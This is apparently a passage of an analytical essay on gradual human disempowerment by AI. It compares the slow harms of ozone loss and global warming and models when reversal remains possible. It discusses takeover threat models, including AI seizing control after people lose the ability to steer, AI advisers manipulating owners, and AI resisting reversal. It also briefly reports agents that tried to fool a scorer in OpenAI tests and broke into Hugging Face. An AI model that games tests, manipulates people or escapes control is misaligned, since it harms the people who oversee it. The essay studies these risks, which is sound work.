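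Forecasts made in 2026 point to the technology arriving within years rather than decades. In his essay of 22 November, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the coming year would have great consequences for the future. As evidence, he cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. A mathematician had announced the proof two days earlier after working with Claude. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many people in San Francisco expect AI to begin improving itself within months. Her essay is based on three weeks of conversations there, so it is better evidence of what people in the city expect than of when AI will begin improving itself.

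Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier and much grimmer forecast. In 2024, the researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. This was his personal estimate, and no data could confirm it.

Capable AI can arrive long before institutions let it make their decisions. Wang himself thinks AI still lacks specialist know-how, experimentation and "plumbing", by which he seems to mean the work of connecting it to everything else. The same gaps slow adoption in hospitals and courts, where contracts, liability and professional rules also have to change. People seem most likely to lose influence at different speeds, within a few years in software and AI research and over decades in farming, law or the civil service. The loss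 could still become irreversible early if the fields that change fastest shape what happens in the others.

Progress in AI might also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress. This is a fair objection to any confident timetable, but a weaker one to the main argument. Companies could keep using existing systems to replace people for many years, and a pause like those of 2026 would only delay the rest.

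### Handing over on purpose

Wang's essay protested against people who would give up control deliberately. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his criticism of a "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wants technology that gives all people more power over their lives, and thinks the whole industry will have to leave its "default path" to achieve this. According to Free Press Journal, he did not say whether Meta is on that path.

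An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists and that it was better than everyone dying. She found this view common in San Francisco. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that in recent decades organisations have succeeded mainly by betting on the future of machines, and that they give more and more of themselves to that future whatever their original goals. This resembles the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and roon works under it.

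Axios reported that leading AI executives were pushing back against the view that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Its sources said this view was common inside Anthropic, though the executives had not named the company in public. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He thinks handing government over to AI would be a terrible idea even if AI governed better, for the same reason that efficiency does not justify a dictatorship. He distinguishes this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often welcomes.

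Gradual disempowerment makes that distinction hard to maintain, though many people would accept it. Drafting a regulation, ranking asylum applications and summarising a thousand letters from voters for a minister are all tasks. A government could automate each of them for good reasons without ever deciding to let AI govern. Amodei recognises that the details are difficult. He suggests slowing or stopping some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, and says that society, governments and others will have to make different parts of the decision.

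Wang has praised a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that AI companies devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to making AI improve itself. This might lower the risk of a sudden loss of control by slowing AI's improvement. It would do nothing to prevent a gradual loss and could make it worse, since customers are the ones who replace people with AI. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, arguing that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

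### Objections and replies

People could lose control even though they will own the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite the engineer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The precedent is imperfect, because the landowners lost out to other people. Christiano imagines investors who own very profitable companies but are surrounded by advisers, presumably automated, who manipulate them into thinking they are changing the world. If human owners did keep control, most people would still lose influence, since a small minority owns most shares, but the result would be rule by the few rather than a loss of control to AI.

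Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, offered a more hopeful view in the comments on Christiano's post, arguing that well-behaved AI would warn people and help them reverse the drift. He thinks a halfway state would be unstable. If people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would quickly use it to build better systems and undo earlier damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano wrote in his replies under *What failure looks like* (2019) that his own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

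Shulman's argument seriously challenges the idea of a long, slow decline. Its weak point is that it treats "people" as a single group. An AI system that serves a bank faithfully will help the bank compete, and one that serves a ministry will help the ministry. These systems could all warn their owners about the general trend and still, when asked, recommend the next round of automation. To reverse the trend, the owners would have to agree to accept a loss together. AI might help them negotiate, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for ordinary people's interests.

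*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that people can protect themselves through politics. They will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments can share out the gains, especially among those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this leaves everyone relying on the state just as the state comes to need them less. But pensioners in many democracies do little paid work and no military service, and politicians court them because they vote. This is good but incomplete evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, since pensioners also have working relatives, and the officials who pay their pensions expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen whether votes alone would protect almost an entire population.

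Others expect a sudden takeover to come first. In his exchange with Shulman, Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably seize control soon after people lost the ability to steer, perhaps within about a year. He described the slow phase at length because he thinks it is the last period in which anyone could act. If he is right, gradual disempowerment may be how people lose their chance to prevent a fast catastrophe, more than a separate catastrophe. It would still need its own safeguards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as different risks and notes that leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities linked to the sudden kind. Testing a single model can't show how much of a country's work it will take over.

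The strongest objection is that the loss might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that for it to be permanent, people must lose their influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. It notes that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how people could lose influence, but say less about why they could never regain it. The reasons they give are the feedback between institutions and the possibility that automated police could stop any revolt. Christiano gave another reason in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees, and argued that people could not eventually undo it because nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it. His argument assumes that AI systems would resist, which gradual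 disempowerment was supposed not to require.

Taking back a job from AI can become harder the longer people wait. Suppose a country lets AI read all its medical scans and stops training radiologists. If radiologists work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, two thirds would remain after ten years, enough to teach a new generation. After 25 years, one sixth would remain, all close to retirement. After 30 years, none would remain, and the country would have to relearn the skill from textbooks or from the AI.

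## Ozone loss and global warming: one slow harm contained, one still growing

A country running short of radiologists could start training them again at any time in the first twenty years or so, but it wouldn't have to do so in any particular year. Ozone loss and global warming are also slow harms, and both have lasted long enough to show what people do with that kind of time. Scientists warned of both in the 1970s, before either had done obvious damage. Governments have contained ozone loss, but global warming is still growing.

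### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The ozone layer, high in the stratosphere, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers had first used CFCs in refrigerators, because they were much less poisonous and flammable than the alternatives, and later used them mostly in spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

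Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts how the industry fought back in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). A senior executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told the US Senate that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", and companies argued that waiting another year for more research would do no harm. But American shoppers soon cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. The cans were easy to do without, so few people minded when the government banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978.

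Most European governments rejected such measures. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and one of its largest companies, Imperial Chemical Industries, made them. American policy stalled after Ronald Reagan became president. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said that, in hindsight, they would not have banned the sprays.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The theory had predicted a slow thinning around the world, and nobody had expected a hole. Susan Solomon, who later served on the nuclear winter committee, helped explain the hole. Clouds of ice and acid form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on them turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

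DuPont supported an international freeze on CFCs in 1986. It had made progress on substitutes, and if every country restricted CFCs, it could sell the substitutes everywhere without competing against cheaper foreign CFCs. In September 1987 more than sixty countries met in Montreal and agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut the United States wanted and the freeze Europe preferred. Poorer countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts, and they later received aid, initially about $400 million. Countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it faced trade restrictions.

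Governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use before scientists had officially confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Sunstein credits scientific assessments of 1986 and 1988 with helping to bring about the treaty, but the 1988 assessment cannot have contributed because it came out after the Montreal meeting.

### A recovery that takes most of a century

Halving emissions would not have stopped CFCs from building up. The amount of a gas that natural processes remove each year is about the total in the atmosphere divided by the gas's average lifetime in years, and the total keeps growing until yearly emissions fall to that level. If the atmosphere holds fifteen times a year's emissions of a gas that lasts 100 years, natural processes remove only 15% as much as people emit each year, so emissions must fall by 85% just to stop the build-up.

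Governments tightened the treaty quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by more than 95%. But even after emissions stop, half of a gas with an average lifetime of 100 years will still be in the air 69 years later. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their levels before the ozone hole.

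The 2022 scientific assessment, sponsored by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the next full assessment will appear at the end of 2026 and its executive summary is already out. In November, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. A year earlier, Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) gave the late 2060s.

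The later date may only be a looser estimate, but industrial leaks could actually delay the recovery. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years (range six to eleven).

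The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, according to NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors it with NASA. An unusually strong ring of winds had trapped cold air over the pole. If chlorine had still been at its 2000 level, the hole would have been roughly 10 to 20% larger. The hole was wide but not as deep as the worst ones of the past, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

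### Warming: an early estimate and a late response

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and most probably by about 3°C. The foreword to its report warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming from carbon dioxide at a concentration *C* is roughly

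3°C × log₂(*C*/280),

where 280 parts per million is the level before industrialisation. The concentration was about 337 parts per million in 1979 and 427 in 2025, which gives an eventual warming of about 1.8°C. WMO put the actual figure at 1.55°C in 2024 and about 1.44°C in 2025. The two numbers don't have to match, because the oceans warm slowly and other pollutants both heat and cool the planet. Charney's central figure has held up well, however. In 2021 the UN's climate panel still gave 3°C as its best estimate.

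Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, thirteen years after Charney's report, just as the Montreal treaty had come thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. But the convention set no numerical limits on emissions, because the United States resisted them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target.

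Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1992 to an estimated 38 billion in 2025, but the policies of the past decade have had some effect. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and by 2025 the UN Environment Programme had lowered its projection under current policies to 2.8°C.

Warming has no single value of *N* in the condition *R* + *D* < *N*. Every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds roughly 0.45°C, so a year's emissions add a little under 0.02°C. Most of that warming lasts for centuries and is hard to reverse. Some parts of the climate may also have sharp points of no return, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but scientists can't date them well. A government that acts late therefore fails to prevent some lasting warming, but it can still prevent a great deal of further warming.

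*R* came early for both harms, at least among scientists. The great difference was in *D*, the time that people needed to act.

### Why the results differed

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Almost every firm, farm and household |
| Substitutes | Mostly ready within a few years | Expensive until the 2010s, and still lacking for some uses |
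| How the US government saw the cost | Tiny compared with the benefit | Larger than the benefit |
| Image of the damage | A hole in a shield, and skin cancer | Many images, none of which stands for the whole |
| Place in the economy | Sprays, cooling, foams and solvents | Energy, transport, steel, cement and food |

Sunstein puts most weight on the cost to the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared three policies in the late 1980s, with costs and benefits to Americans in 1985 dollars:

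| Policy | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 | Benefit (billions) | Cost (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% | – | – |
| The US acts alone | 10.4% | 49% | $1,373 | $21 |
| The Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% | $3,575 | $21 |

By these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had joined. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage, since nearly as much ozone would have been lost by 2100 as with no controls. The figures also depend on predictions of skin cancer deaths as late as 2165, which the EPA barely discounted despite how far off they were. Sunstein accepts that people can question the numbers but argues that what mattered was how officials saw the bargain at the time. They saw the Kyoto Protocol as a bad bargain because prominent studies predicted that it would cost Americans far more than they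 gained.

Daniel Magraw, who worked for the American government during most of the 1990s, disagrees. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (Magraw 2008), he writes that no generally accepted cost-benefit analysis strongly influenced policy on Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, a Senate hostile to environmental treaties, and the close ties between President George W. Bush's administration and the oil industry. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush why he would not sign, the president reportedly answered that it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw also thinks Sunstein understates how much more uncertain the effects of warming were than those of ozone loss, and how many more activities caused warming.

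Magraw was there, so he is a good witness to how officials made their decisions. But Reagan's administration also disliked regulation, and it pushed for a strict ozone treaty. Industry's attitude had changed by then because it had other products to sell. Many of the political obstacles Magraw lists, such as ties to oil and coal, reflect who expected to pay. The range of activities he describes also helps explain why the cost looked so high. The two accounts disagree about whether officials calculated the costs, but much less about why one treaty was easier than the other.

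Europe's history supports the view that cost mattered. In the late 1970s, British and American officials could read the same research on ozone, but they drew opposite conclusions, which matched what their industries stood to lose. On climate, the positions reversed, and Britain became keener to act than the United States. Imperial Chemical Industries also became more willing to give up CFCs once it saw a market for the replacements.

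The ozone hole probably mattered less than people remember. Americans gave up spray cans a decade before anyone had seen the hole, because they already feared skin cancer and could imagine losing a protective shield. European negotiators knew about the hole and still asked for only a freeze. The hole seems to have helped in the last two years before the treaty, when the American government was divided and the Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

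The United States had also restricted CFCs at home before it asked other countries to do the same. With Kyoto, it tried to negotiate international limits on greenhouse gases before adopting domestic ones. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) observes that an American administration can't usually create a domestic policy by negotiating it abroad first. It also notes that dealing with warming affects virtually all economic activity.

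Poorer countries had reasons to hold back from both treaties. India and China pointed out in the 1980s that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of the CFCs. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many countries also had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer. Because substitutes for CFCs were cheap, a few hundred million dollars helped to bring poorer countries into the ozone treaty. A similar sum would not have paid for new power stations, and developing countries refused any limits under Kyoto until rich countries had shown they would cut their own emissions.

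The ozone treaty is also being used to limit warming. Many of the first substitutes for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to phase these down too, and WMO expects this to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Solar power became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s and then spread fast, as the CFC replacements had. This suggests that the cost of substitutes matters a great deal, though so far countries have mostly added solar power to fossil fuels rather than replacing them.

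### How people get used to slow change

Scientists can measure a slow change with instruments, but voters mostly judge it by what they are used to. People who grow up with a damaged river or hot summers may take them as normal, which researchers call a shifting baseline. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues measured how fast this happens. They collected more than two billion US Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 and calculated how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week.

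People posted more about the weather when it was unusually hot or cold for the place and season, but they soon posted less if the same temperatures kept coming back. This pattern is best explained by people comparing the weather with what they had experienced roughly two to eight years earlier. Extreme temperatures still made the tone of their posts more negative, so people were still uncomfortable even though they remarked on the weather less.

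A baseline that moves this fast can hide almost any steady change. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year and people compare it with the weather *L* years ago, the change they notice is

*r* × *L*.

With *r* = 0.03°C and *L* = 5, that is 0.15°C. It stays at 0.15°C even after the temperature has risen by 3°C over a century.

The study has limits as evidence about politics. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and someone who no longer posts about a hot week may still vote for a carbon tax. Moore and colleagues measured what people found worth mentioning, which is different from what they believed or would support.

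In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Grace Liu, Jake Snell and colleagues tested whether presenting the change differently would make a stronger impression. They showed people the history of a town's winters. Some participants saw a graph of average temperatures, which rose gradually. Others saw a graph of whether the local lake had frozen each year, and it froze less and less often. Both graphs described the same underlying trend. Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town.

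Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data rated the impact 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This means a randomly chosen person who saw the lake data would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. Further experiments with 398 people suggested that this was because the lake data gave the impression of a sudden shift, although the climate had changed gradually.

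This is a moderate effect on an answer people gave just after looking at a graph, and the experiments don't show that it would last or change how anyone votes. But it may help explain why the ozone hole was such a powerful image. The hole has no real edge. Scientists count an area as part of it if the ozone overhead falls below 220 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick). That threshold made a gradual thinning look like something that was either there or not.

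Officials could track human control over AI in a similar way. An index of automation that rises from 41 to 43 is easy to ignore, but if a power company tested every year whether its staff could run the grid without AI, the first failure would be news. However, the company could make the test too easy by holding it when demand is low, such as on a Sunday in spring.

### What AI shares with each case

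A handful of companies make the most capable AI systems, just as DuPont, Imperial Chemical Industries and a few others once made most of the world's CFCs. Some AI companies have also begun to ask for binding rules, perhaps partly because, like DuPont, they expect to restrain themselves and want their competitors to have to do the same. These similarities are most useful for preventing a sudden loss of control, which might start inside one of these companies.

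Gradual disempowerment looks more like warming than ozone loss, because millions of people would cause it by using AI for reasons as ordinary as driving to work. If AI spreads through the whole economy, stopping its use would be expensive for almost everyone. But AI has spread much less than fossil fuels had by 1979, so governments have a chance that climate negotiators never had to act before the economy depends on it.

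AI also resembles warming in that American leaders expect the United States, as the leading state, to lose wealth and power if it slows down. Their view could change, as Washington's view of CFCs did, if they came to believe that Americans would be among the first to suffer from a loss of control to AI. The EPA could persuade officials about ozone because it could count skin cancers, but nobody has a comparable figure for the influence people would lose to AI.

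Loss of control to AI is harder for outsiders to measure than either gas. Anyone with the right instrument can sample the air, but no sample could show how many of a ministry's decisions people still make. In 2018 scientists used air samples to show that someone was still making a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

The availability of substitutes is the hardest condition to judge. People did not have to give up refrigeration to save the ozone layer, because chemists could replace the CFCs in refrigerators with other coolants. Similarly, cars almost everywhere ran on leaded petrol for decades, but refiners could make petrol without lead, and by 2021 no country still sold leaded petrol for cars. Carbon dioxide is different because burning fossil fuels produces both the energy and the gas.

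A safer AI system might be a good substitute for one that resists being switched off, since customers don't want the resistance. Gradual disempowerment is different because it comes from something customers pay for, a system that makes decisions so that people don't have to. Firms might keep some of the benefit if AI only advised and people had enough time and skill to refuse its advice, but that would cost more, and it is unclear how many firms would choose it.

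This argument rests on very few cases. Every condition favored containing ozone loss over containing warming, so comparing the two can't show which conditions decided the result or whether a country could succeed without one of them. Scholars also chose the conditions after they knew the outcomes. Tobacco, asbestos and acid rain would together make a better test than ozone and warming do. Even then, every case would involve physical damage that doctors or chemists could eventually measure, which may not be true of a loss of control.

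## When slowness makes a catastrophe harder to stop, and when it helps

Ozone loss and global warming were both slow, but governments contained only ozone loss, so speed alone can't explain the difference. Speed doesn't reliably predict the outcome in the other cases either. Officers stopped false missile alarms within minutes, but the American and Soviet governments did not prevent an arms race in the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet bomb.

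The table compares all the cases. The race for superintelligence stands for the danger that deterrence might limit.

| Case | Trigger | Time to harm | Time to the point of no return | Who can stop it | Who gains if it continues | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False missile alarm | Test data, a faulty chip or sunlight | Under an hour, if leaders launch | Minutes | Duty officers and leaders | Nobody | Officers checked and waited |
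| Nuclear winter | Burning cities | Weeks for the cold, a year or two for the famine | The day of the fires for the soot, about a year for the famine | Leaders before the war, governments that share food after it | Nobody | Has not happened |
| Nuclear arms race | Hiroshima, then rival bomb projects | No nuclear war so far | About four years, to keep the bomb to one country | Two governments | Each government, while the other builds | Treaties limited it after 1962 |
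| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents trying to fool a scorer | Two months from the first note to the break-in | Not reached | OpenAI | OpenAI, while its tests run | It faded, then OpenAI shut down the tests |
| Race for superintelligence | Perhaps AI that automates AI research | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps very short | A few companies and governments | Whoever expects to win | Has not been settled |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | Years to decades | Unknown, perhaps before anyone suffers | Many governments, firms and voters together | Nearly everyone, at each step | Nothing yet |
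| Ozone loss | Growing use of CFCs | Decades | Not reached | A few companies and their governments | CFC makers, until they had substitutes | The Montreal Protocol |
| Global warming | Growing use of fossil fuels | Decades | No single date | Almost every government, firm and household | Almost everyone who uses cheap energy | Slowed, not stopped |

Most of the dangers people stopped were ones that a few people could stop without losing much. Duty officers had nothing to gain from a war, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. The arms race and global warming continued because the people who could have stopped them expected to lose security or wealth by doing so. Eight cases are weak evidence for a general rule, especially when several haven't happened or haven't ended.

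Ord drew a similar contrast between nuclear weapons and climate change, in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes. A handful of powerful people control the weapons, while climate change is the sum of small effects "from the choices of everyone in the world". A slow harm often involves more people, because over decades it has time to spread through the economy.

### How slowness gets in the way

A sudden disaster gives people a date and something definite to argue about. After the attack on Hugging Face, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, members of Congress asked questions, the industry made a pledge, two other AI companies made disclosures, and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to ban superintelligence. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes a quieter warning, a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now" that more than 200 economists and AI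 researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A minister could agree with every word and still have no reason to act this month instead of next year. Any slow harm can lack an event like the attack, and people also get used to slow change, as they do to hot weather.

Many slow harms bring a benefit at every step, such as getting a driver to work or helping a bank approve loans faster. Kulveit and colleagues point out that limits on AI would mean giving up some of its value, and that the more people give up, the harder they will try to get around the limits. Developers can't easily remove the source of the danger either. As Chin notes, the general ability that could lead to a gradual loss of control also makes AI useful, so most safeguards have to come later, when people decide how to use it. Salami tactics also rely on small steps,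 but someone plans them, and others can expose the plan.

Responsibility for slow harms is often unclear as well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are fairly optimistic about controlling AI, compare transport with social media in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). When a car or plane crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Critics blame social media's recommendation systems for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm these systems cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. A gradual loss of human influence would be more like the social media case, because no identifiable victim could sue.

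Delay can also make a slow harm harder to reverse. A coal-fired power station may run for forty years, and people who have bought houses far from any railway can't simply give up their cars. With AI, people can also lose the skills they would need to do without it, as would happen in a country that stopped training radiologists.

The most serious obstacle is that people may lose the means of correction. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but chemists could still measure the damage and parliaments could still ban the chemicals. AI could change the ministries, courts, newspapers and police through which people would correct a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens can question a human official, whereas an AI system's reasoning may be too complex to review without more AI. People can also lose the means of correction without AI, as when a government slowly takes over the courts and the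 press, but among the slow harms compared here, only gradual disempowerment involves this loss in full.

| Obstacle | Ozone loss | Global warming | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event to rally around | Until the hole appeared | Yes | Yes |
| Gains at every step | Mostly for a few industries | Yes | Yes |
| Unclear responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rising cost of reversal | Slight | Yes | Yes, through lost skills |
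| Loss of the means of correction | No | A little, through lobbying | Yes |

### Why time usually helps

Nobody can recall a launched missile, but a slow harm leaves people time to find out what is going wrong, repair it, pass laws against it, and try again if they fail. If a yearly review has a 20% chance of catching a problem, the chance that at least one review catches it is 49% after three years and 89% after ten. This assumes that the reviews are independent. Ten reviews may be little better than one if every reviewer relies on the same misleading figures.

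Writers on AI have long made this argument about the speed of progress. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom contrasted a slow takeoff, in which AI rises from human level to far beyond it over decades or centuries, with a fast one that takes minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, people could test different policies, train experts and build new institutions. In a fast one, they would have to rely on what they had already prepared. Chin compares a sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile. Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote in March, but this did not stop the army from overthrowing his government in September.

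In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in one year. He expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful systems arrived, so those systems would not take people by surprise. But he also pointed out that AI would start to change the world sooner on this path. A slow takeoff in his sense could therefore still be too fast for any parliament to respond to.

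Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change. They distinguish four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in research need not cause a sudden change in society. For example, nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, hired differently and gave workers more freedom.

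The limits are tighter where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individual people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. One reason for this caution is that complex models can fail in ways their makers did not foresee. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on the doctors' own diagnoses.

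Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could not safely let them learn by crashing. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, although four companies, including Tesla, are too few to prove it. They add that firms in the garment, steamboat, mining and aircraft industries also competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost.

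"AI as Normal Technology" argues against requiring a person to approve every decision an AI system makes, because the person would start approving decisions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. It favors methods that engineers already use, such as audits, alarms that alert a person to unusual events, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can undo. A guide in the newsletter of the same name argues that the long chain between a new ability and its effects gives people "many points of leverage".

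The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 supports both sides. In less than half an hour, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the American stock market, and the market rebounded. Chin observes that the market collapsed within minutes but traders had taken years to automate it, so a slow change can make a sudden failure possible. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new curbs on trading that followed as evidence that regulators can respond. Regulators could respond because the crash had left their authority and expertise intact.

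### Doubts about the time available

Slowness can help prevent a catastrophe only if there is enough time to act. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformation to happen "over decades" and judges that preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track". In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to show how much people rely on AI in 2026.

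The AI 2027 team, which wrote a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, also expects progress to be continuous. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, the team predicts a sharp acceleration once AI automates AI research. A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the related objection that the effects may be gradual only at first. The slow stage would then be a poor guide to how much time remains.

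The July attack is also hard to fit into the argument. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But that attack came out of a test inside OpenAI, so firms' slow adoption of AI gave no protection. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before misusing it either. Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, security experts could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before attackers find them.

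The disagreement about gradual harms depends on what work people will still have to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of giving AI its tasks and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. If they are right, institutions will keep needing people and have less reason to neglect them. They regard the damage AI could do to equality, trust and democracy as extremely serious but probably not existential. They also think market forces will preserve the supervisors' jobs, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This is convincing as long as people are better than AI at catching those mistakes. If AI becomes the better supervisor, a firm could save money by replacing the human supervisors too.

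### Recognition, agreement and reversal

In the condition *R* + *D* < *N*, the time needed to act, *D*, covers two tasks. People have to agree on what to do, which takes a time *A*, and then reverse the harmful change, which takes a time *V*. Counting from the start of the process, they succeed only if

*R* + *A* + *V* < *N*.

Suppose *N* is 19 years, the time it took the workers' share of income to fall to a quarter of its starting value in the earlier example. If people recognise the danger after 12 years, take 5 to agree and need 6 for the reversal, they finish in year 23, four years too late. If they recognise it after 6 years and take just as long to agree and act, they finish in year 17 and succeed.

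Reversal may take longer the later it begins. Let it take 6 years at the outset, plus *g* years for every year that passes before people start. Then

*V* = 6 + *g*(*R* + *A*).

If each year of delay adds three months, *g* is 0.25. People who recognise the danger after 6 years and agree after 5 more now need 8.75 years for the reversal. They finish nine months too late. With 5 years for agreement, the deadlines are:

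| Extra reversal time per year of delay | Reversal must begin before year | People must recognise the danger before year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 8.0 |
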